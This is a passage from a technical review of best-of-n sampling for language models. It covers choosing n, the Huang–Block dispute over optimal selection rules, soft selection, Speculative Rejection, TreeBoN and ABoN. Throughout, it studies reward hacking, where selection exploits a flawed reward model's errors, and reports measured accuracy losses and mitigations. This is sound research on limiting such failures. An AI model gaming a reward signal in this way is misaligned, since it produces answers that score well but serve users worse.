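If the lower group never has the larger spread, or the run never reaches n*, the software continues to the planned n. The table compares the method with ordinary best-of-n for a planned n of 8,192. In each pair of accuracies, the first is for the full run and the second is for early stopping.

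| Reward model | All problems | Problems with reward hacking | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
| RewardBench 2 team's Llama model, 8 billion | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping saves candidates with almost no loss of accuracy, but simply halving the planned n to 4,096 would have done nearly as well, saving 50% of the candidates and lowering overall accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Early stopping also recovers only part of the accuracy lost to reward hacking. On the affected problems, the four reward models had accuracies of 16% to 25% at n = 32, so the method usually stops too late, as expected if n* tends to lie beyond the peak.

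The method can fail because it assumes that the group with the higher mean is the correct one. If wrong answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread, accuracy falls and then recovers, so stopping early misses the recovery. This happened in only 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1 point between the means would reduce that to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%. The method has no clear basis for open-ended questions, where answers don't divide into correct and wrong.

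### Using one label per prompt

Many companies instead have a log that records each prompt, the one answer the user saw, and some feedback on that answer. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that builds an assistant on another company's language model. The manufacturer can request more answers from the model but can't see their probabilities, and it has no feedback on answers that users never saw.

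The log is still informative, because best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. To find the rank, the software generates a pool of new answers to the logged prompt and calculates the fraction that score lower than the logged answer. It then multiplies each logged outcome by this factor and averages the results over all prompts. For n = 4, the factor is 2.9 for an answer of rank 0.9 and 0.5 for one of rank 0.5.

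At large n, nearly all the weight falls on the few logged answers that happened to rank near the top. With 3,973 logged prompts and n = 256, the estimate is about as precise as an ordinary average of 25 outcomes. To reduce this noise, the method adds a model that predicts the outcome from an answer's score. The estimate becomes

average predicted outcome of the best-of-n winner + average of weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome).

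The first part uses every answer in the pools, and the second corrects the prediction model's errors using the real feedback. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. On GSM8K, confidence intervals from the weights alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide at n = 256.

Even the narrower intervals can be too wide to show which n is best. For Qwen with OASST, the 95% interval at n = 256 was 22.5 percentage points wide, while the true loss was 1.5 points. The interval contained the true value only 85% of the time. Picking the n with the highest estimate is therefore risky, since chance error may have made that estimate the highest.

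To guard against this, Schweisthal and colleagues estimate how much each n improves on a single answer and calculate a lower confidence limit for that improvement. They set the limits so that all should hold at once with 95% probability. The developer uses the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero.

The researchers simulated the log 100 times by revealing the correctness of one random answer per training problem, then checked the chosen n on the test problems. For Qwen with OASST, where the right choice was n = 1, picking the n with the highest estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of the runs and by 0.8 points on average. With the fallback, accuracy fell in 14% of the runs and by 0.2 points on average. Using the weights without the prediction model reduced accuracy in 1% of the runs.

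When the reward model is good, the fallback rule's caution sacrifices some accuracy. With Skywork, best-of-256 raised Gemma's accuracy by 23.7 points, but the fallback rule often chose a smaller n and gained only 20.6 points, or 16.2 without the prediction model. For Qwen, the rule gained 2.2 of a possible 3.1 points with the prediction model and 0.4 without it. More feedback would narrow the confidence intervals and allow larger values of n, but feedback on typical answers does this slowly because few of them rank near the top.

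## Is best-of-n the best way to select? A dispute of 2025 and 2026

A well-chosen n limits the damage that a flawed reward model can do, but best-of-n still returns the candidate with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that another rule can make better use of the same candidates and scores, with a stronger guarantee than best-of-n has for any n. A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-n with the right n is as good as any rule can be, apart from a logarithmic factor. The results are compatible because the two papers, which share Adam Block as an author, use different measures of quality and reward error.

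### Reward error and coverage

Huang and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time. In their setup, each answer has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the reward model's score estimates. They square the difference between the score and the true reward, then average the squares over the reference model's answers. The square root of this average, ε, is the size of a typical error.

They compare the selector with an imagined better model. The selector's regret is the better model's average true reward minus its own. Regret depends on coverage, which is how much probability the reference model gives to the better model's answers. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the better model's answers, of each answer's probability under the better model divided by its probability under the reference model. A high C means poor coverage. If the reference model is right 5% of the time, and the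 better model gives the same correct answers but no wrong ones, each correct answer is 20 times as probable under the better model, so C is 20.

Any method that can only sample answers and score them has a regret of at least ¼·√C·ε in some cases, however many candidates it draws. With C = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.06.

### Why best-of-n can fall short

The regret of best-of-n has two parts. The first arises because a small pool of candidates may contain nothing as good as the better model's answers, and it shrinks roughly like C/n. The second comes from the reward model's mistakes, which matter more as n grows. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as before, so the average squared error among the winners can be up to n times ε². A typical error on a winner can therefore be as large as √n·ε.

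For example, suppose a reward model is accurate except on 1% of answers, which it overrates by 0.5. Its ε is 0.05. But a pool of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and the extra 0.5 will often put that answer first. The error on the winner is then ten times ε.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most C/n + √n·ε. This sum is smallest when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3). At that n, it grows with the error like ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable regret grows only like ε. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the unavoidable regret 1,000 times smaller, but the bound for best-of-n only 100 times smaller. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n, there is a case with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is of the order of ε^(2/3). There are also cases in which the regret keeps growing like √n.

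Raising n makes good answers more likely to appear in the pool, but it also makes the choice depend more heavily on the reward model's highest scores.

The guarantee is much better if no single ratio is far above the average. This condition fails if, for example, a better model gives almost the same answers as the reference model, but 0.1% of the time gives answers that are 1,000 times as probable as under the reference model. The average ratio C is then only about 2, while the largest is 1,000. The condition can hold when answers are simply right or wrong, because every correct answer can have the same ratio, as in the example with C = 20. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n then matches the unavoidable regret up to a logarithmic factor.

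### Selection with a χ² penalty

The alternative rule, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate settings. It aims for the distribution that maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty called the χ² divergence. To compute the penalty, take the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, subtract 1, square the result, average over the reference model's answers and halve it. The distribution that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by

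max(0, (r − t)/β),

where r is the answer's score and t is a threshold that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below t are never returned. Above t, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score. The algorithm approximates this distribution as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the multipliers of the candidates average 1.
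3. Go through a batch of n candidates one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier, (1 − t)/β.
4. Return the first accepted candidate.

The proofs use a new batch in step 3, while the experiments reused the first one. If the algorithm accepts nothing, it returns one more random answer, but in the experiments it returned the best-of-n winner.

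The number of candidates needed grows with the largest multiplier. When the multiplier grows linearly with the score, its maximum is about 1/β. A KL penalty makes it grow exponentially instead, and it can reach about e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the largest multiplier is about 10 in the linear case and 22,000 with the KL penalty, so the linear version needs far fewer candidates.

With β near ε/√C, the regret is on the order of √C·ε, which matches the unavoidable regret up to a constant. This takes about √C/ε candidates, or 89 for C = 20 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best n for best-of-n in the same case is about 54. Drawing more candidates does not weaken the new method's guarantee. Results that start out better than the guarantee can still get worse as n grows, but they cannot fall below it. The developer still has to find a good β, because C and ε are usually unknown.

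### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K, on harder competition problems, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew random subsets from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single answer, for the weakest and strongest of four reward models.

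| Language model | OASST: best-of-8,192 | OASST: χ² method | ArmoRM: best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM: χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the χ² method avoided the losses of best-of-n. With ArmoRM, it gained less than best-of-n, although only the difference for Mistral clearly exceeds the margin of error. On one problem the researchers examined, ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every wrong one, so the χ² method's caution could only make selection worse.

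The comparison also favors the χ² method because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. With OASST, a developer who tuned n could at least have set it to 1 and avoided the loss. Huang and colleagues themselves report that the two methods perform about equally well when n is tuned. Sriraman and Block say that tuned best-of-n mostly did better in those experiments, either reaching higher accuracy or needing fewer samples.

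This agrees with the theory that best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they are in these tests. Its proven disadvantage should appear only when answers can be partly good. Huang and colleagues tested one such case, using 128 open-ended prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

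Sriraman and Block object to measuring a reward model by its squared error, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while squared error depends on their size. Suppose the reference model gives four answers with equal probability, and three reward models score them.

| Answer | True reward | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
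| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.002 |
| Pairwise error | | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Model Y's scores are half of Model X's, so the two models rank the answers identically, and best-of-n with either one always picks the candidate in the pool with the highest true reward. Yet Y's squared error is 14 times X's. Model Z has the smallest squared error of the three but ranks answer 2 above answer 1. At large n, best-of-n with Z nearly always returns answer 2. This lowers the true reward by 0.1 and the win rate against a fresh answer from 87.5% to 62.5%.

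The χ² method does depend on the size of the scores. With β = 0.1, its target probability of returning answer 1 is 62.5% under Model X but only 54% under Model Y. Halving β along with the scores would remove the difference.

The last row of the table shows the pairwise error, the measure that Sriraman and Block use. It is the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree on which of two random answers from the reference model is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. Human comparisons provide the same kind of information, whereas squared error also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores.

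### Why best-of-n is optimal for win rate

Sriraman and Block also replace average reward with the win rate against a fresh answer from the reference model, measured by true reward. The selector's shortfall is the better model's win rate minus the selector's.

The shortfall again has two parts. The first comes from disagreements between the reward model and the true reward. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as probable, so it makes these disagreements at most n times as common and adds at most n times the pairwise error. The second part comes from limited coverage. A selector that can make no answer more than M times as probable as before cannot reproduce the share of the better model's probability that lies above M times the reference model's. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1,000, this share is only 0.09% at M = 100, so limited coverage adds very little to the shortfall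 of best-of-100.

Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most n times the pairwise error plus the excess at M = n. Sriraman and Block then prove that no method that samples and scores can guarantee a shortfall below the smallest value this sum takes as n varies. Best-of-n with the right n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

Rare answers explain most of the difference from the earlier result. The cases where best-of-n does badly on average reward involve answers that are very improbable under the reference model but have a high true reward. Missing these answers can lower the average reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate. An answer better than 99% of the reference model's answers wins 99% of comparisons, so one better than 99.99% adds less than one percentage point, however much higher its reward is.

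The guarantees do not carry over from one measure to the other. A small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward. Conversely, Sriraman and Block construct cases where the χ² method's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger than their own method's, even with the best β.

Neither theory helps much in predicting results with an ordinary reward model. If a reward model ranks 10% of pairs wrongly, n times the pairwise error reaches 100% at n = 10, and the bound no longer rules out any result. Many reward models make more mistakes than that and still improve answers at larger n. The theorems describe worst cases and show how guarantees improve as the error shrinks.

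### Choosing at random from the top

Best-of-n can still overoptimize when win rate is the measure, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n candidates and returns a random one from the top n/M, rounded up. If M = 16, this is ordinary best-of-16 when n = 16, and a random choice among the ten highest-scoring candidates when n = 160. M limits how far selection can go even as n grows, and a single overrated answer matters less in a larger pool.

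For large n, the output has the same distribution as "rewind-and-repeat" with a threshold that one answer in M passes. With M = 16, its win rate by the reward model's scores approaches 96.9%, at a KL divergence of 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 reaches 94.1% at 1.84 nats.

The bound on the variant's shortfall is M times the pairwise error, plus the excess at M, plus 1/n. Only the last term depends on n, so more candidates can only improve the guarantee. The variant doesn't need the χ² method's threshold calculation or acceptance step, but the developer has to choose M instead of n, which is no easier. Sriraman and Block report no experiments. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the most common method wherever a decline at large n is not a concern.

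### Which measure fits which use

Win rate suits chatbots and writing assistants, where developers learn about quality mainly from comparisons. However, the theorem concerns comparisons with the reference model itself, while popular benchmarks often compare answers with those of a stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend their results to this case, but the term for reward error is multiplied by L, the largest ratio of any answer's probability under the competitor to its probability under the reference model. L could be very large if the competitor is much stronger.

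Average reward is a better measure than win rate when the size of a difference matters, as with money lost or severity of harm. A medical assistant that gives slightly better advice in 99% of cases and dangerous advice in the rest would have a win rate of about 99%. Its average reward would show the problem if the dangerous advice received a large enough negative reward.

When answers are simply right or wrong, accuracy and win rate rank selection methods the same way. If selected answers are correct with probability a and fresh answers with probability b, the win rate is ½ + (a − b)/2, so each percentage point of accuracy adds half a point to the win rate. Both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

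Choosing n is a problem under either measure. The ideal n depends on the reward model's error and the coverage for each prompt, but developers usually set one n for all prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins for a given prompt. A method that tolerates a large n is therefore useful even if best-of-n with a perfectly chosen n would do as well.

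### Several reward models instead of one

Before this dispute, researchers had mostly tried to repair the scores. Coste and colleagues trained several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest score any model gave it or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, so that an answer overrated by only one model would no longer win. In their experiments with a simulated judge, both methods almost eliminated the fall in quality at large n and improved best-of-n results by up to 70%.

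Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members often share errors. Scoring with an ensemble also takes several times as much compute as scoring with one model, since every member has to score every candidate.

### Preferring typical answers

Another approach is to make unusual answers harder to select. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for similarity to the other candidates, so an answer unlike all the others needs a much higher score to win. This requires comparing every pair of candidates, or 130,816 comparisons for n = 512. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* relates such adjustments to robust optimization,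 which protects against the worst errors the reward model might plausibly make. In that paper's tests, a simple adjustment for answer length did better than the earlier versions.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer at one layer. The training examples are ordinary answers that the language model wrote to training questions, and they need no labels. The network's prediction error is larger on answers unlike these examples, so the error measures unfamiliarity. The selector subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. This adds about as much computation as the scoring takes.

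The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST. They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
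| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that using OASST hurt results there, and that a developer should check whether the reward model helps before adding a penalty to it.

Some of the improvement may come from the format of the answers. The instructions were to put the final number on a marked last line. For one question, OASST gave its highest score among 1,000 candidates to a long, wrong answer that lacked this line. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th place. For another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th place to first. A familiar format is useful evidence of correctness in these tests, but it may be less useful for essays or conversation.

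More accurate prediction did not improve selection. Larger networks cut the prediction error on the training task by about half, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the small networks. Yu and colleagues think that the larger networks also learned to predict strange answers, which makes those answers harder to detect. When the researchers replaced the reward model's representation with the output of a random network, the penalty did not raise peak accuracy.

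Yu and colleagues consider the χ² method too conservative because it keeps the output close to the reference model as a whole, which also holds back good but unusual answers. Their own penalty has a similar weakness, because it can hold back excellent answers that are unfamiliar.

### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, favoring high scores more strongly as λ grows. The table shows how four rules would choose among the four answers about boiling an egg. For the χ² method, it gives the algorithm's target probabilities.

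| Rule | A (score 1.4) | B (−2.1) | C (2.3) | D (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| χ² method, β = 0.5 | 27.5% | 0% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top half | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 1 | 27.6% | 0.8% | 67.8% | 3.7% |

Soft selection treats the two good answers almost the same way the χ² method does, but it occasionally returns "Three minutes" or the remark about protein. Its advantage is that it needs no threshold.

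*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows with λ fixed, the output distribution approaches the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. With λ = 4, this bound is 0.21 nats for 64 candidates and 0.01 for 1,000. With λ = 10, it is 5.5 nats for 1,000 candidates, so when selection is strong, the bound is useful only with a very large pool.

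The paper illustrates the benefit with a model that can give only three answers. For this model, ordinary best-of-n stays far from the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n is about 50. For long answers, ordinary best-of-n is already close to that trade-off, so the main benefit of λ is finer control. These results do not address errors in the reward model.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, add those errors. They first replace each score with its rank among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, which removes the dependence on scale that Sriraman and Block criticize. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the answers were. Ordinary best-of-n worked well with a strong reward model, but with a weak one its results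 deteriorated at large n, and soft selection reduced the damage. Harmlessness with the weak reward model stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every setting, so soft selection avoided a small loss but did little to improve the answers. The χ² method performed about equally well. The researchers found soft selection easier to implement and tune, though they still had to search for a good value of λ.

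Their theory also compares upper limits on regret, and for some values of λ the limit is lower for soft selection. This does not show that soft selection does better. Regret cannot exceed 1, but in the paper's numerical example the limit works out at about 9.3 for best-of-256 and, at its lowest, about 5 for soft selection.

### Answers the reference model rarely gives

None of these methods can do better than oracle selection, because they all choose among answers the reference model has written. If that model solves a problem once in a million tries, 1,000 candidates include a solution only 0.1% of the time. A 95% chance of including one requires about 3 million candidates, or 900 million tokens at 300 tokens per answer.

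Sriraman and Block prove that, even with a perfect reward model, matching a model that makes good answers M times as probable can take about M candidates. Penalties and soft selection make rare answers even less likely to be chosen, so they protect against rare mistakes partly by losing rare good answers too.

A model often has a tiny chance of producing a correct long answer because many steps must all go right. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If the software drew four versions of each step and kept a correct one whenever it appeared, the whole solution would succeed 27% of the time, for about the same computation as four complete attempts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a simplified model of text to make the same case for selecting parts instead of whole answers.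 Selecting parts requires a scorer that can recognize a good step before the answer is finished, which most reward models were not trained to do.

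## Speculative Rejection: stopping weak candidates early

A scorer that can judge unfinished answers can also reduce the compute that best-of-n needs, because the software can stop generating candidates that look weak. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, did this with ordinary reward models. On a single GPU, their method reached scores that ordinary best-of-n needed thousands of candidates to match. Other methods finish every candidate but draw fewer for prompts where extra candidates would help little. Unlike training a model on its best answers, all these methods leave the language model unchanged.

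### What 64 answers cost

Suppose Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, writes 64 answers of 500 tokens each, and a reward model of the same size scores them. If each answer grows by 50 tokens per second, the approximate costs, ignoring the prompt, are:

| | One answer | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 500 | 32,000 |
| Arithmetic for generation (trillion operations) | 8 | 512 |
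| Reward model calls | 0 | 64 |
| Arithmetic for scoring (trillion operations) | 0 | 512 |
| Memory for the finished answers | 0.07 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Generation time, all answers at once | 10 seconds | 10 seconds or somewhat more |
| Generation time, one answer after another | 10 seconds | 640 seconds |

As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. Scoring takes as much arithmetic as generation here because the reward model also processes every token once, but scoring takes far less time.

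The memory holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Llama 3 8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token. After 50 tokens, the cache for the 64 answers takes up 0.4 GB, a tenth of its final size. The weights of the two models take up another 32 GB throughout.

Even when a server generates the answers in parallel, the delay can grow with n. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons. Some answers may have to wait for room on the server, a larger batch is more likely to include a very long answer, and each step takes longer when the server is processing more answers. Requests from other users add to the delay.

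### How Speculative Rejection works

Speculative Rejection uses the memory that ordinary best-of-n leaves empty early on. For each prompt, the software does the following:

1. Start many more candidates than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. Generate all of them in parallel until memory is nearly full.
3. Score every candidate, finished or not, with the reward model.
4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α and free their memory.
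5. Continue with the rest, repeating steps 2 to 4 whenever memory runs low.
6. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

Suppose the GPU has room for 32,000 tokens of answers, which is enough for ordinary best-of-64 in the example above. With α = 0.5 and 320 candidates at the start, the run looks like this:

| Candidates | Length reached | New tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 100 | 32,000 |
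| 160 | 200 | 16,000 |
| 80 | 400 | 16,000 |
| 40 | 500 | 4,000 |

The total is 68,000 tokens. Best-of-320 would use 160,000 tokens and need five times the memory. The reduction in scoring is smaller. If the reward model reprocesses each surviving answer from the beginning each time it scores, it processes 116,000 tokens instead of 160,000.

The run generates about twice as many tokens as best-of-64, but it doesn't necessarily take twice as long. When a GPU generates only a few answers at once, it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so extra candidates add little delay.

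A small α keeps more candidates and gives higher final scores, but it takes slightly longer. With α = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

### Whether early scores predict final ones

The method works only if candidates that score well early tend to score well when complete. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help stealing money from a bank account. An answer that began by refusing scored 2.92 early and 8.19 when complete, while one that began by describing how hackers start scored −1.88 early and −0.50 when complete.

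Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every answer whose early score was below that of the eventual winner would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. The winner's early score can't be known in advance, so the algorithm removes a fixed fraction of the answers instead. They also report that early and final scores were positively correlated on 100 randomly chosen prompts.

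A moderate correlation between early and final scores can be enough to keep the eventual winner, because its final score is so extreme. If the scores are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 320 candidates has about a 95% chance of surviving a cut that removes half of them. With a correlation of 0.3 the chance is about 82%, and with no correlation it is 50%. Repeated cuts lower these chances, but if the best candidate is removed, the best survivor may score nearly as high.

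Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) dispute the assumption in *TreeBoN*. They found that scores after a third of an answer correlated little with final scores, even when the text stopped at a natural break. Jiahao Qiu and Mengdi Wang worked on both *TreeBoN* and Speculative Rejection. The two papers used different reward models and cut the answers at different points, which may explain the disagreement. A developer can check a particular reward model by scoring a few hundred answers twice, once partway through and once at the end.

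### Matching thousands of candidates on one GPU

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and several reward models of similar size. They ran it on one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, which could complete at most 120 answers at once with ordinary best-of-n. They then doubled n repeatedly up to 3,840, which would take 32 GPUs to finish in a similar time.

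With Llama-3-8B and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection reached a score that ordinary best-of-n would need 16 to 32 GPUs, or 1,920 to 3,840 candidates, to match. The advantage varied between pairs of models and was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version. Its answers are shorter, so memory fills less often and there are fewer rounds of rejection.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared the selected answers with those from best-of-120. The table gives win rates with ArmoRM as the reward model and α = 0.5.

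| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-240 | 60.7% | 50.5% | 49.9% |
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

With Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection did about as well as best-of-960 and much worse than best-of-3,840. With Llama-3-8B, it beat best-of-3,840 by 14 points. A larger starting pool is unlikely to explain that gain, since ordinary best-of-n had stopped improving by n = 480. Early rejection may favor answers that begin well, and GPT-4 Turbo may also rate those answers higher. The paper gives no error bars.

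In another experiment, the score was the average log-probability of an answer's tokens under the language model itself. For Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection nearly matched best-of-3,840 with about a thirtieth of the GPU time. This score suits early rejection well because each token's contribution is fixed as soon as the model generates it.

Some of the speedup may come from better software. Speculative Rejection ran on a purpose-built system, while the baseline used a standard Hugging Face function whose efficiency varies between models. Sun and colleagues say this function partly explains an unexpectedly large speedup for Mistral-7B.

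### When early rejection fails

Early scores are of little use when the quality of an answer depends on its ending. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may be identical until the last line, where one has an arithmetic mistake. A reward model gives them the same score before then, so Speculative Rejection may drop the correct one. An answer that starts with a long plan or a clarification may also score low at first and turn out best.

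The same α can reject too few candidates for one prompt and too many for another, because the link between early and final scores varies. Sun and colleagues suggest adapting the rejection rate to the prompt, or training reward models to predict the final score from an unfinished answer.

Early rejection would also help less on a busy server. The experiments gave each prompt a whole GPU, but a commercial server fills spare memory with other users' requests. Early rejection would still generate fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-n with a large n, but its extra candidates would have to compete with those requests for memory.

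Matching the score of best-of-3,840 is also useful only if higher scores still mean better answers at that n.

### Branching from the best beginnings

TreeBoN replaces the candidates it drops. In its usual setup, the language model writes 128 beginnings, each a quarter of the maximum length. TreeBoN keeps the best 32 and has the model continue each one in four ways, which makes 128 again. It repeats this until the answers are complete. It generates as many tokens as best-of-128, but more of them follow promising beginnings.

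Qiu and colleagues score unfinished answers with a second language model trained by DPO, which makes preferred answers more probable. For each token, they divide its probability under the DPO model by its probability under the original model and take the logarithm. They then add up these logarithms, giving later tokens less weight. They still use an ordinary reward model to choose among the finished answers.

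TreeBoN with only eight beginnings used about 6% of the computation of best-of-128, and GPT-4 preferred its answers in 55% of comparisons. When an ordinary reward model also scored the unfinished answers, TreeBoN was only slightly better than best-of-n at equal computation. Much of the benefit therefore depends on having a suitable DPO model.

Qiu and colleagues also compared TreeBoN with an early version of Speculative Rejection, using about as many tokens as best-of-16. Against best-of-16, TreeBoN won 63% of comparisons with answers of up to 192 tokens and 55% with answers of up to 384. The early version of Speculative Rejection won 50% at the shorter length and 49% at the longer one. That version rejected candidates only once and did not fill the GPU's memory with extra candidates, so these results are weak evidence about the final version.

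TreeBoN's benefit also depends on the length limit. On GSM8K, with a reward model that scores each step, TreeBoN raised accuracy from 44% to 51% when answers were limited to 192 tokens. With 384 tokens, best-of-128 already got 97% right, which left almost no room for improvement, and TreeBoN got 96%.

### Sharing a budget among prompts

Some prompts have little to gain from more candidates, because the answers they produce are all about equally good. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, shift part of the sampling budget from such prompts to others in the same batch. Their method has two rounds:

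1. Draw the same number of answers for every prompt and score them.
2. For each prompt, estimate the distribution of scores by placing a small Gaussian curve around each observed score and adding the curves together.
3. Use this estimate to simulate how much the best score would rise with one more answer, two more, and so on.
4. Assign the remaining answers one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.
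5. Generate all the assigned answers in a second round and return the best answer to each prompt.

Assigning answers one at a time gives the best allocation for the estimated distributions, because each extra answer to a prompt adds less than the one before.

Suppose two prompts have Gaussian scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for prompt P and 2 points for prompt Q. The first round draws 10 answers for each, leaving 20 in the budget. An eleventh answer would raise the expected best score by 0.024 points for P and 0.095 for Q. Even the last of the 20 would add 0.029 points for Q, more than an eleventh would add for P, so Q gets all 20.

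| Allocation | Answers for P | Answers for Q | Sum of expected best scores above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 4.67 |
| Adaptive | 10 | 30 | 4.85 |
| Equal, larger budget | 24 | 24 | 4.87 |

The adaptive allocation does almost as well with 40 answers as an equal split does with 48. In a real run, the allocation depends on both the observed scores and their spread. If Q had already produced an exceptional answer, the software would allocate more of the remaining answers to P.

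Raman and colleagues give an example in which each answer is either right or wrong. The model answers one prompt correctly on 95% of attempts and another on 5%. With 25 attempts per prompt, the hard prompt has a 72% chance of getting at least one correct answer. If each prompt instead gets 10 attempts and the remaining 30 go to any prompt still unsolved, that chance rises to 87%.

The main experiments tested 50 batches of five AlpacaEval prompts with each of 12 pairs of language and reward models. Each batch averaged 120 answers per prompt, 90 of them from the first round. In the median batch, ABoN's total score beat that of an equal split between 54% and 62% of the time, depending on the pair. ABoN did about as well as an equal split that had a 20% larger budget. Its advantage generally grew with batch size.

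ABoN adds up scores across prompts, so it treats a one-point gain as equally valuable for every prompt. It also cannot help with a single prompt. Jacobson and colleagues point out that, with only one prompt, it would generate the full number of answers in two rounds and take about twice as long as ordinary best-of-n.

### Stopping when another answer costs too much

A method for single prompts has to decide when to stop sampling. Economists call this Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best one. Weitzman showed in the 1970s that, when the prize distributions are known, the person should continue while the expected improvement from another box exceeds its price.

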